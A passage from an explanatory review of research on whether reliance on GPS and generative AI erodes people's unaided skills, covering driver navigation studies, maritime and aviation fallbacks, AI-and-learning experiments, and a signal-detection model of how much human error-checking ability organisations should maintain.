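Drivers with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps and relied less on a mental map. These relationships were weak, and even the strongest, for landmarks noticed, accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation between drivers. Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as light users, so they could still find the objects, but they seem to have remembered the objects' locations less flexibly.

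The statistical evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest, because Dahmani and Bohbot used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. In an ordinary two-sided test of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be significant, and none of the correlations with lifetime hours does. However, 16 of the 55 correlations in their full results were significant by their own standard, all in the expected direction, and chance alone would produce only about three. Many of the measures overlap, so the 16 results are not independent, but they do make pure chance a less likely explanation.

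### What the retest adds

The retest is the more important part of the study because it followed the same people over time. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned it, and when they invited all 50 drivers back after about three years, many had moved away or could not be reached.

The correlation of −0.68 is large, but 13 people are too few to estimate it well. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which here meant drawing 1,000 new samples from the original data. This works poorly with 13 people, since every new sample contains only those same 13. The standard formula gives a similar interval for the −0.68, but gives about −0.85 to 0.12 for map drawing and about −0.77 to 0.35 for landmarks used. That leaves only one clear result among the seven in the table, and it comes from a round scored out of four.

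The results also differ between the two rounds with new pairs. Lifetime GPS use was related to performance in the first round but not the second among the 50 drivers, while later GPS use was related to performance in the second but not the first among the 13. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that the second round also measures how well people learn from their mistakes in the first, which could explain one of these patterns but not both.

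The correlations also do not show how much skill anyone lost. They indicate that heavier users' scores changed for the worse relative to lighter users', but the article does not give the average change. The correlation of −0.68 could come from a group in which nearly everyone declined, or from one in which light users improved and heavy users stayed the same.

### Which came first

Dahmani and Bohbot think it unlikely that a poor sense of direction leads people to use GPS more, because drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did not rate their own sense of direction any lower (*r* = 0.07, interval −0.16 to 0.27). They rated it on a standard questionnaire with statements such as "I very easily get lost in a new city".

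This argument works only if the self-ratings reflect the ability that GPS supposedly damages, and in this study they did not. Drivers who rated themselves higher learned the first maze faster but did worse once the pairs changed (*r* = −0.25), and their ratings had no significant relationship with any score in the second maze. A driver who had a poor spatial memory but overestimated it could have relied on GPS from the start. For the retest, the correlation between GPS use and the change in self-rating was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. It would have been more useful to check whether drivers with low maze scores at the first test later used GPS more.

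Other researchers have found that heavy users do rate their sense of direction lower. In a survey of young adults by Topete and colleagues, self-rated sense of direction correlated at −0.46 with use of turn-by-turn directions. They point out that each could affect the other, since unsure people may use GPS more, practise less and become even less sure.

Topete and colleagues also gave 61 of these people an objective test. Participants learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then pointed towards buildings they could not see and placed all eight on a blank map. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (*r* = −0.34). The correlation between performance and reported use of turn-by-turn directions was −0.23, which was not significant. If lack of practice were the main cause of poor performance, one would expect use to matter at least as much as a feeling of dependence,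 but 61 people are too few to tell whether the two correlations differ.

### Larger studies and experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis, *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled results from 18 studies. Greater GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the environment (*r* = −0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (*r* = −0.25). Its correlation with wayfinding, meaning success in choosing and following a route, was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. The researchers rated 69 percent of the studies in their wider review as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

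The wayfinding result is weak evidence about fallback capacity, because eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review tested people while they were using GPS. The results on environmental knowledge are also less consistent than the average suggests. All five studies that compared people's existing GPS use with their knowledge found a negative relationship, but such studies cannot separate cause from effect. In the six experiments that assigned people to use GPS or something else, GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. Most of these experiments measured what people learned on one trip, and someone who learns little about a street while following GPS may still be able to learn it without GPS.

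The largest test of unaided wayfinding found that people who relied more on GPS did not take longer routes. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), 817 people played a game in which they memorised a map and then steered a boat to a series of checkpoints without it. The study measured reliance on GPS with six of the seven questions that Dahmani and Bohbot had used. The estimated effect of reliance on distance travelled was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.03, where a negative number means a shorter route.

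This result comes from about 16 times as many people as the Montreal correlations, so it deserves more weight on whether GPS users can still reach a destination. The game did not measure how many landmarks people notice, so the result does not contradict the finding that GPS users notice fewer. The questions about GPS use covered only the past month, so someone who had recently started to rely on it would score the same on them as someone who had relied on it for ten years.

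Only one of the experiments in Miola's review tested wayfinding before and after a long period of GPS use. In *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (2018), Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues gave 17 people glasses with built-in GPS for three months and compared them with 16 people who walked without GPS. The change in how well people found places in a virtual city without a map did not differ significantly between the groups. But the glasses group had used GPS for only 33 hours on average, and a study this small would reliably detect only a large effect. Assignment was also not random, because people who already wore spectacles went into the comparison group. Brain scans suggested weaker links between the hippocampus and some other regions in the glasses group, but the researchers tested more than 120 links without correcting for the number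 of tests and called the result exploratory.

More recent studies have not strengthened the case for harm. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks. Participants' phones logged the time they spent in Google Maps, so this measure did not rely on memory. Neither the logged time nor participants' own estimates of it were significantly related to their spatial orientation. However, two weeks of use may not reflect people's habits over years.

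*Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) compared turn-by-turn directions with a plain map of the route in a field study of 195 pedestrians. The two groups made similar numbers of errors and sketched the route about equally well afterwards. By contrast, the developers of Soundscape, an app that plays a sound from the direction of the destination, report in Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory* that their users formed better mental maps than people given turn-by-turn directions. The developers have an interest in that result, but it is plausible because their users had to choose the route themselves.

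### Getting there with and without GPS

GPS may help some drivers go out when they would otherwise stay at home. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 or over. Those who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for those who did not. More frequent users rated their own orientation lower but did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. Among drivers with poorer wayfinding scores, GPS users also drove more than non-users.

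People who drive more may have more need for GPS, so this does not prove that GPS keeps older people driving. But if it does, some of them are making trips they could not make without it. Their mobility has improved, but their fallback capacity on those trips is close to zero, and neither a memory test nor their annual mileage would show this. Researchers could test it directly by asking them to drive to an unfamiliar address without GPS, while allowing road signs, a paper map and directions from passers-by. Someone with a poor spatial memory could use those aids to arrive without trouble.

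### When ships and aircraft lose the signal

For a navy or an airline, the fallback also depends on equipment, procedures and who is on duty. Before satellites, ships far from land relied on celestial navigation. The navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, notes the exact time and works out a line on which the ship must lie. Two or more of these lines cross at the ship's position. A skilled navigator can usually get within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a narrow channel. The method also fails when clouds hide the sun and stars.

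The US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation course in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended training across the fleet in 2006. The Navy brought the training back for ship navigators in 2011, and the Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. By then some officers had learned the method but not used it for years and needed practice, while others had never learned it and needed a full course. The decision to restore training does not show how many crews still had the skill. To measure that, the Navy would have to switch off GPS at sea and record how long each crew took to fix its position and how accurate the fix was.

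Interference with satellite signals can unintentionally test fallback skills. Jamming drowns out the signal, so a receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing sends a false signal, so the receiver may show a wrong position that looks normal. A crew can respond to jamming by switching to another method, but it has to notice spoofing first, which requires checking GPS against radar, landmarks or depth even when nothing seems wrong.

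In 2008 the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland jammed GPS off the English coast and sailed one of their ships, the *Pole Star*, through the area. Several of the ship's systems failed or gave false positions, and alarms sounded on the bridge. The crew knew the jamming was coming, so the trial was a better test of the equipment than of how people would cope with a surprise.

Even a fully skilled crew may be unable to complete a flight without GPS. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because of GPS interference. Airline pilots can also navigate by radio beacons, but the approaches in use at Tartu required GPS. Finnair suspended the route for about a month until the airport had an approach that did not require GPS. Testing the pilots' memory or their ability to navigate by beacon would not have predicted the suspension. To know whether it can keep operating,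 an airline has to check whether the crew, the aircraft and the airport on each route can all manage without GPS.

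## Students, programmers and support staff when the AI is removed

Researchers can take away a chatbot much more easily than an airliner's automation, and they can decide at random who gets it. Several studies of generative AI are therefore randomised experiments, which were rare in the research on pilots, doctors and drivers. But most of the AI experiments measured how much people learned with AI, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

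### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

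Only the practice period differed between classes. One group of students worked with their notes and textbooks. A second had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered whatever they asked, and a third had a tutor based on the same model. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints but not the answer. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores as shares of the available marks.

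| Group | Practice with help | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 13.7 points higher (up 48%) | 5.4 points lower (down 17%) |
| Guided tutor | 36.1 points higher (up 127%) | 0.4 points lower (down 1%) |

The 17 percent is a relative fall, from about 32 marks in 100 to about 27. The 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 10 marks, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the chatbot did some harm than it is of the size of that harm. For the tutor, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 marks to a gain of about 2. Students with the tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but apparently learned no more than students with a textbook.

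The chatbot might have harmed learning by misleading students or by doing their thinking for them. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers repeatedly asked it that question, it was right 51 percent of the time. But its errors lowered practice scores much more than exam scores. On problems that it reliably solved, the estimated exam loss was still 3.5 marks, although that figure alone is not statistically significant. This supports Bastani and colleagues' view that students used the chatbot as a crutch. The tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the experiment cannot show how much of its advantage came from the hints.

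Students who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, even high-achieving students were too optimistic. A school that relied on practice scores and student surveys would have concluded that both tools worked.

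### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept running alongside other functions, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, covering Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

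The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. As a share of the score without AI, either gap is much larger than the 17 percent loss in the Turkish experiment. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for the students with the chatbot. But the study had only 52 people, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

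The gap was widest in debugging, the skill a programmer most needs when AI-written code goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI clearly helped participants finish the tasks, which the average does not show. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

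Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
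| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people who used the AI to understand Trio averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The twelve who left the coding or debugging to it averaged about 33 percent. This suggests that people can use an assistant without learning less, but the participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The highest average also comes from only two people.

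Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, so the effect does not seem limited to beginners.

Participants in an unaided test may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of those told to work without AI used it, and about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a group that worked without it.

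### Lost practice or lost effort

A low score immediately after losing the AI may reflect less effort as well as less learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked, then lost it without warning for the last three problems.

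In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final fraction problems, and those who had not solved 74 percent. This gap probably overstates the effect of using AI, because the researchers excluded people who got too few of the early problems right, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing participants beforehand, and the gap was smaller, with 71 percent solved in the AI group and 77 percent in the other. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly and the other group 89 percent. The AI group skipped 8 percent of these questions, compared with 1 percent in the other group.

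In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those participants solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, though again the participants chose how to use the AI.

People do not forget how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour, so forgetting does not explain the gap. Some of it must come from practice, because the comparison group had just worked through 11 more problems unaided. Some may come from reluctance to try after getting instant answers, especially as pay did not depend on solving the problems. The Polish colonoscopy study leaves the same uncertainty, because the doctors may have been less attentive without losing skill. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, straight after removing the AI, so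 they could not tell whether the effect wore off by the next day.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested students again after a week and found that AI had helped them. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students allowed to use AI, mostly GPT-4o, scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later. The test had only five questions, so 6.7 points is about a third of a question. Some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

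Shen and Tamkin had used the same model and found the opposite, probably because the AI took over different parts of the work. Students with AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching, which is probably better preparation for questions about gene editing. People learning Trio, however, practiced by writing and repairing code. An assistant can leave more time for learning when it takes over a chore, but people lose the chance to learn when it does the exercise for them.

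### Support staff during outages

When an AI service breaks down, its users have to work without it, which provides an unplanned test of their unaided skill. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used such outages to study customer support staff at a large software firm. The firm had introduced an assistant that followed live chats with customers and suggested replies, which staff could send, edit or ignore. In data on 5,172 staff, access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by about 30 percent among the less skilled and less experienced.

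The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. In one, on 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without AI suggestions rose from the usual 30 to 40 percent to almost 100. Chats during outages were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the AI arrived, or roughly 6 to 11 minutes less than the earlier average of 43. If staff had merely been relying on the assistant, their chats should have been at least as slow as before they had it.

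The time staff saved during outages also grew the longer they had the assistant. After one month, they were not much faster than before they got it, but after three months they were. This is what one would expect if they were gradually learning from its suggestions.

The estimates are noisy, however, and oddly suggest that staff saved more time during outages than when the assistant was working. With it working, chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that outages were not random and that customers may have been asking about different things during them. They could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether staff solved the problem.

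Staff who had followed the suggestions closely from the start became much faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not, even after months of access. Both groups were gaining experience on the job, so experience alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But people keen to learn may have been more willing to try the suggestions, and they might have improved anyway.

The average may also hide a loss among the best staff. When the assistant was working, the most skilled staff solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers, yet they followed its suggestions more and more. The outage analysis groups staff by how closely they followed the suggestions, not by skill, so it does not show how the most skilled performed without the assistant.

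### Why the suggestions taught and the chatbot did not

Tool design probably explains much of the difference between the support staff and the Turkish students. Students could copy a finished answer, whereas support staff had to decide whether a suggested reply fitted the conversation and then saw how the customer reacted. Staff adopted only about 38 percent of the suggestions, and many chats had no suggestions, so they kept doing the job themselves. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, gives a similar explanation but calls it a hypothesis, because neither study varied these features separately.

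The comparison groups also matter, because AI can more easily improve on poor training than on good practice. Students without the chatbot had a textbook and problems chosen to prepare them for the exam, while support staff without the assistant had brief weekly coaching in which managers often just told them to be quicker. The tests differed too, since a support worker can reuse a good phrase from an earlier chat, but a student facing a new problem has to understand the method. Finally, the students took their exam the same day they practised, whereas the staff showed little benefit after a month.

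In the Turkish experiment, a better-designed AI removed the harm but produced no benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial that found a clear gain from AI designed to coach. In that trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. These studies suggest that the effect of AI on unaided skill can be negative, close to zero or positive, depending largely on whether the person still does the part that needs learning.

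A firm could test this by giving some staff finished replies and others only hints, then switching off both tools at random times. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised trial of an AI assistant for customer service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Customers' ratings improved most for the staff who had started with the lowest ratings, as the American results would suggest. The study leaves long-term learning and deskilling to future research. A similar trial could include planned outages to study deskilling at little extra cost.

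### Experienced workers

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, with engineers approving it. It is therefore important to know whether experienced programmers can still work well alone after years of working this way, but there is very little direct evidence.

The closest thing to an outage study of programmers used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises an analysis of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work. Less experienced users improved on both, which the review *AI and jobs* (2025) takes as a sign that ChatGPT may have been holding them back.

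This is mildly reassuring, but ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, so programmers had little time to lose any skill. Some may also have evaded the ban or used other AI tools. An outage today would be much more informative, especially if researchers compared programmers who had relied heavily on AI for years with similar programmers who had not.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. The mistaken belief matters more for measuring fallback skills, because programmers who misjudge whether AI is speeding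 them up may also misjudge what they could do without it. The tasks without AI were in effect unaided tests, and repeating them with the same people every year could reveal a decline, provided the tasks stayed equally difficult.

Lenharo describes a 2018 study of a group of experienced accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This loss resembles skill atrophy much more closely than a poor score on a quiz about an unfamiliar library does, though the study covers only one group, and the system had done the work for them for a very long time.

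Surveys do not show how well people perform without AI. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent, and people became less confident that they could prove the answers to harder problems correct. Both results are self-reported. The researchers also scored answers to four maths problems, but participants could use ChatGPT, and there was no comparison group.

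Accuracy was 95 percent on the easiest problem and 48 percent on the hardest, which is a difference between problems, not a decline over time. The percentages may not describe the same people, since the first three are consistent with a group of 21 and the last with a group of 23. The study shows how quickly one small group took up AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could manage without it.

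### Stronger models

The support staff used a model from OpenAI's GPT family that was in service by 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The Turkish students used GPT-4, the Trio learners and most of the American undergraduates used GPT-4o, and Liu's participants used GPT-5. Much stronger models are now in use, including agents that carry out long programming tasks with little help, so the percentages in these studies may not apply to them.

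The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and those who used GPT-4, but students could copy answers from either. Learning may change more when people no longer have to break a problem into questions or catch the AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because composing a question required some thought. This seems likely for people who hand over the whole task. But a stronger model could also be a better tutor, so it may widen the gap between good and bad uses.

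### A decline in which nobody gets worse

Never-skilling can reduce an organisation's fallback capacity even if no individual loses any skill. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers who can all find serious errors unaided. Each year ten of them leave, and the firm hires ten newcomers who learned with AI, only five of whom can do this. After five years about 80 of the 100 programmers can still do it, and after ten years about 67. Retesting the same people every year would show no decline. To detect it, the firm would have to test each year's newcomers against the standard their predecessors met.

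Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found signs of such a change among American maths students. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning platform owned by McGraw Hill, where most of the researchers work. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

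On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 70 percent correctly, that would be a drop to about 64 percent. The interval is wide, ranging from a drop to 57 percent to almost no change. On unsupervised tests, the relative odds rose by 85 percent, so if a college had tested its applicants at home, their maths would have seemed to improve.

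The supervised result comes from 6,698 answers, a small part of the data. The records do not show which students used AI, or which students never learned the material and which learned it but soon forgot. Still, a general decline in ability after the pandemic should have affected graph problems too, and it would not explain why unsupervised scores went up.

The way people practise may also be changing from one intake to the next. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practised in a style consistent with AI help, and that the shift did not come from established users taking up AI. The comparison is descriptive, so it does not prove that AI caused the change. If AI did cause it, measurements of established users would miss most of the change.

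## A test for how much checking ability an organisation must keep

A firm that tests newcomers against the standard their predecessors met still has to decide whether that standard is high enough. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a way to calculate how high it should be. In their main example, staff review changes to an important software service with the help of an automated checker. If the checker breaks down, or the software changes so much that the checker no longer covers it, the staff have to find errors alone until the firm repairs the checker or trains more people. The firm would choose the share of errors they must find during that time, calculate how much skill this takes, and test whether the staff have it. The proposal's numbers come from a model, not from a real organisation.

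### Hits and false alarms

The share of errors that a reviewer finds, called the hit rate, is a poor measure of skill by itself, because someone who rejected everything would find every error. A test therefore has to include sound work too, and count how often the reviewer wrongly rejects it. This is the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two rates in the sensitivity index, d':

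d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. A reviewer who finds half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound work has a d' of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Someone who guesses rejects sound and faulty work equally often, so their d' is 0.

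The formula assumes that every piece of work looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. The level of suspicion follows a bell curve for sound work and another of the same width, with a higher centre, for faulty work, and d' is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The reviewer rejects anything whose level of suspicion is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and rejects more sound work, but doesn't change d'. The reviewer with a d' of 1.645 would find 78.9 percent of errors by accepting a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5.

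The sensitivity index d' measures how well people tell good work from bad, separately from how willing they are to reject it. If a team finds fewer errors after adopting AI but its d' has not changed, its members can still judge the work as well as before but have become less willing to reject it.

### Separating the staff from the checker

Staff who use a checker have two sources of evidence, their own judgement and the checker's output. If the sources' errors are unrelated and staff combine the two sources as well as possible, the square of the combined d' equals the sum of the squares of the sources' d' values.

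To see why, give each source a suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1. The score averages 0 for sound work and d' for faulty work, where d' is d₁ for the staff and d₂ for the checker. The best way to combine the scores is to multiply each by its source's d' before adding them, which gives the better source more weight. The total averages 0 for sound work and d₁² + d₂² for faulty work. Its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²), because the variances of unrelated quantities add. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives a combined d' of √(d₁² + d₂²). Sources with a d' of 3 and 4 therefore give a combined d' of 5.

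Gan and Gan use this to divide up a team's performance. In their example, the staff find 50 percent of errors without the checker and 91.1 percent with it, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent in both cases.

| Who is checking | Errors found | d' | d' squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without training in the task | 12.6% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Current staff alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Current staff with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
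| Staff alone, if they met a 90 percent target | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

The checker contributes 6.25 (8.96 − 2.71). Of the remaining 2.71, people with no training in the task would supply 0.25, so training and practice account for the other 2.46, which Gan and Gan call capability.

To find 90 percent of errors on their own, the staff would need a d' of 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.926. Squaring this gives 8.56, and subtracting the untrained 0.25 leaves a required capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times their current 2.46. The d' itself has to rise by 78 percent. Which figure better reflects the effort required depends on how training works. In the model, training adds to capability, the squared measure, but only a real training programme could show whether this assumption holds.

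People often fall well short of the sum of squares. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue dots, sometimes with help from an automated aid that was right 93 percent of the time and had a d' of 3. The aid raised people's d' by only about 0.5, leaving them about 1.0 below what they could have achieved by combining the evidence perfectly. In two of the experiments, people clearly did worse on average than they would have if the less accurate of them had simply copied the aid.

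In the first experiment, people alone had a hit rate of 82 percent and a false-alarm rate of 14 percent. With the aid, the rates were 90 and 10 percent. Based on these averages, the aid raised people's d' squared by about 2.6, although the aid's own d' squared was 9. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 127 people, who fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

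Gan and Gan turn this weakness into a test. If the firm also scores the checker alone on the same cases, the firm can compare how much the checker could add with how much it does add. A gap may arise because the staff and the checker miss the same errors, because the staff defer to the checker's mistakes or ignore its good advice, or because the checker reports only pass or fail and so discards some of its evidence. The gap does not affect the estimate of the staff's own skill, which comes from testing them without the checker.

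### A reserve for the training lag

Even if staff meet the target on the day the checker fails, they may fall below it before new training helps, so Gan and Gan add a reserve. Its size depends on the survival rate, *q*, and the training lag, *L*. The survival rate is the fraction of capability that remains after one period without new practice or training, and the training lag is the number of periods before new training has a useful effect.

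Suppose the required capability is 1, 90 percent survives each period, and training takes four periods to help. Staff who start with exactly 1 have 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729. New training arrives only after that. To have at least 1 in the last of these four periods, they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. In general:

starting capability ≥ required capability × *q*^−(*L*−1)

The exponent is *L* − 1 because the staff make their first decisions before they have lost any ability. If the lag were twelve periods instead of four, they would have to start with about 3.2 times the requirement.

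In their main simulation, Gan and Gan assume that 85 percent of capability survives each period. With a four-period lag, staff would then have to start with a capability of 13.5 instead of 8.31 to meet the 90 percent target. They would have to find about 98 percent of errors at the start to still find 90 percent at the end.

The firm needs a smaller reserve if training is already under way. In the simpler example, if trainees due to qualify add 0.1 in each period, they replace what the staff lose, and a starting capability of 1 is enough. The firm also needs less if the interruption is certain to be short. Staff who leave lower the survival rate, and experienced recruits count as additions.

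The least realistic assumption is that checking by hand during the interruption does not help the staff keep their skill. With the checker gone, they would be doing the work they had stopped practising. Gan and Gan accept that this practice would reduce the reserve needed. The reduction may be small if nobody can tell the staff which errors they missed, so it seems reasonable to treat the formula as a cautious estimate.

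### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

As a checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors while the checker is working. Without a checker, one more unit of capability would let the staff in the example find about 11 more errors in every 100. It would let them find about 7 more alongside a weak checker (d' squared of 2.25) and about 0.1 more alongside an excellent one (d' squared of 16). An organisation that weighs the cost of training and practice against the errors they prevent will therefore maintain less skill as its checker gets better.

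Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each bore the full cost of every missed error and anticipated that its staff would lose skill. The checkers were unavailable 20 percent of the time, in interruptions averaging about eight periods. The figures below describe a checker that fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Capability | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
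|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

All of these are model outputs based on parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They show that a sensible organisation could end up with a weak fallback, but not that real ones do or that the loss would be this large. The last column also depends on the organisation starting to rebuild at once and on training still working as well as before. Models that predict near-permanent loss make less optimistic assumptions.

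The organisation with the best checker isn't making a mistake by its own standard either, since over the long run it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those errors are and whether anyone requires a minimum standard.

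An organisation can set a minimum standard for staff skill and still benefit from using the best checker. In the simulation, requiring staff to be able to find at least half of the errors on their own at all times adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisations already keep enough skill. With the best checker, the requirement raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807 (in the model's units), still much less than the 1.203 for the intermediate checker. On these numbers, the organisation should buy the best checker and pay to keep its staff in practice.

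An organisation may not keep the required checking ability voluntarily if other people suffer most of the harm. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 percent of the harm, it keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and finds 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker first fails.

An organisation cannot decide how much skill to keep from average uptime alone, because the pattern of interruptions matters as well as their total length. Gan and Gan compare long interruptions with ones that occur at random in 20 percent of periods. When interruptions are long, a first unit of capability is worth more than twice as much during an interruption as while the checker works (4.38 against 1.98). When they occur at random, it is worth 2.46 in either state, because an interruption today does not make one tomorrow any more likely.

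### When the result holds

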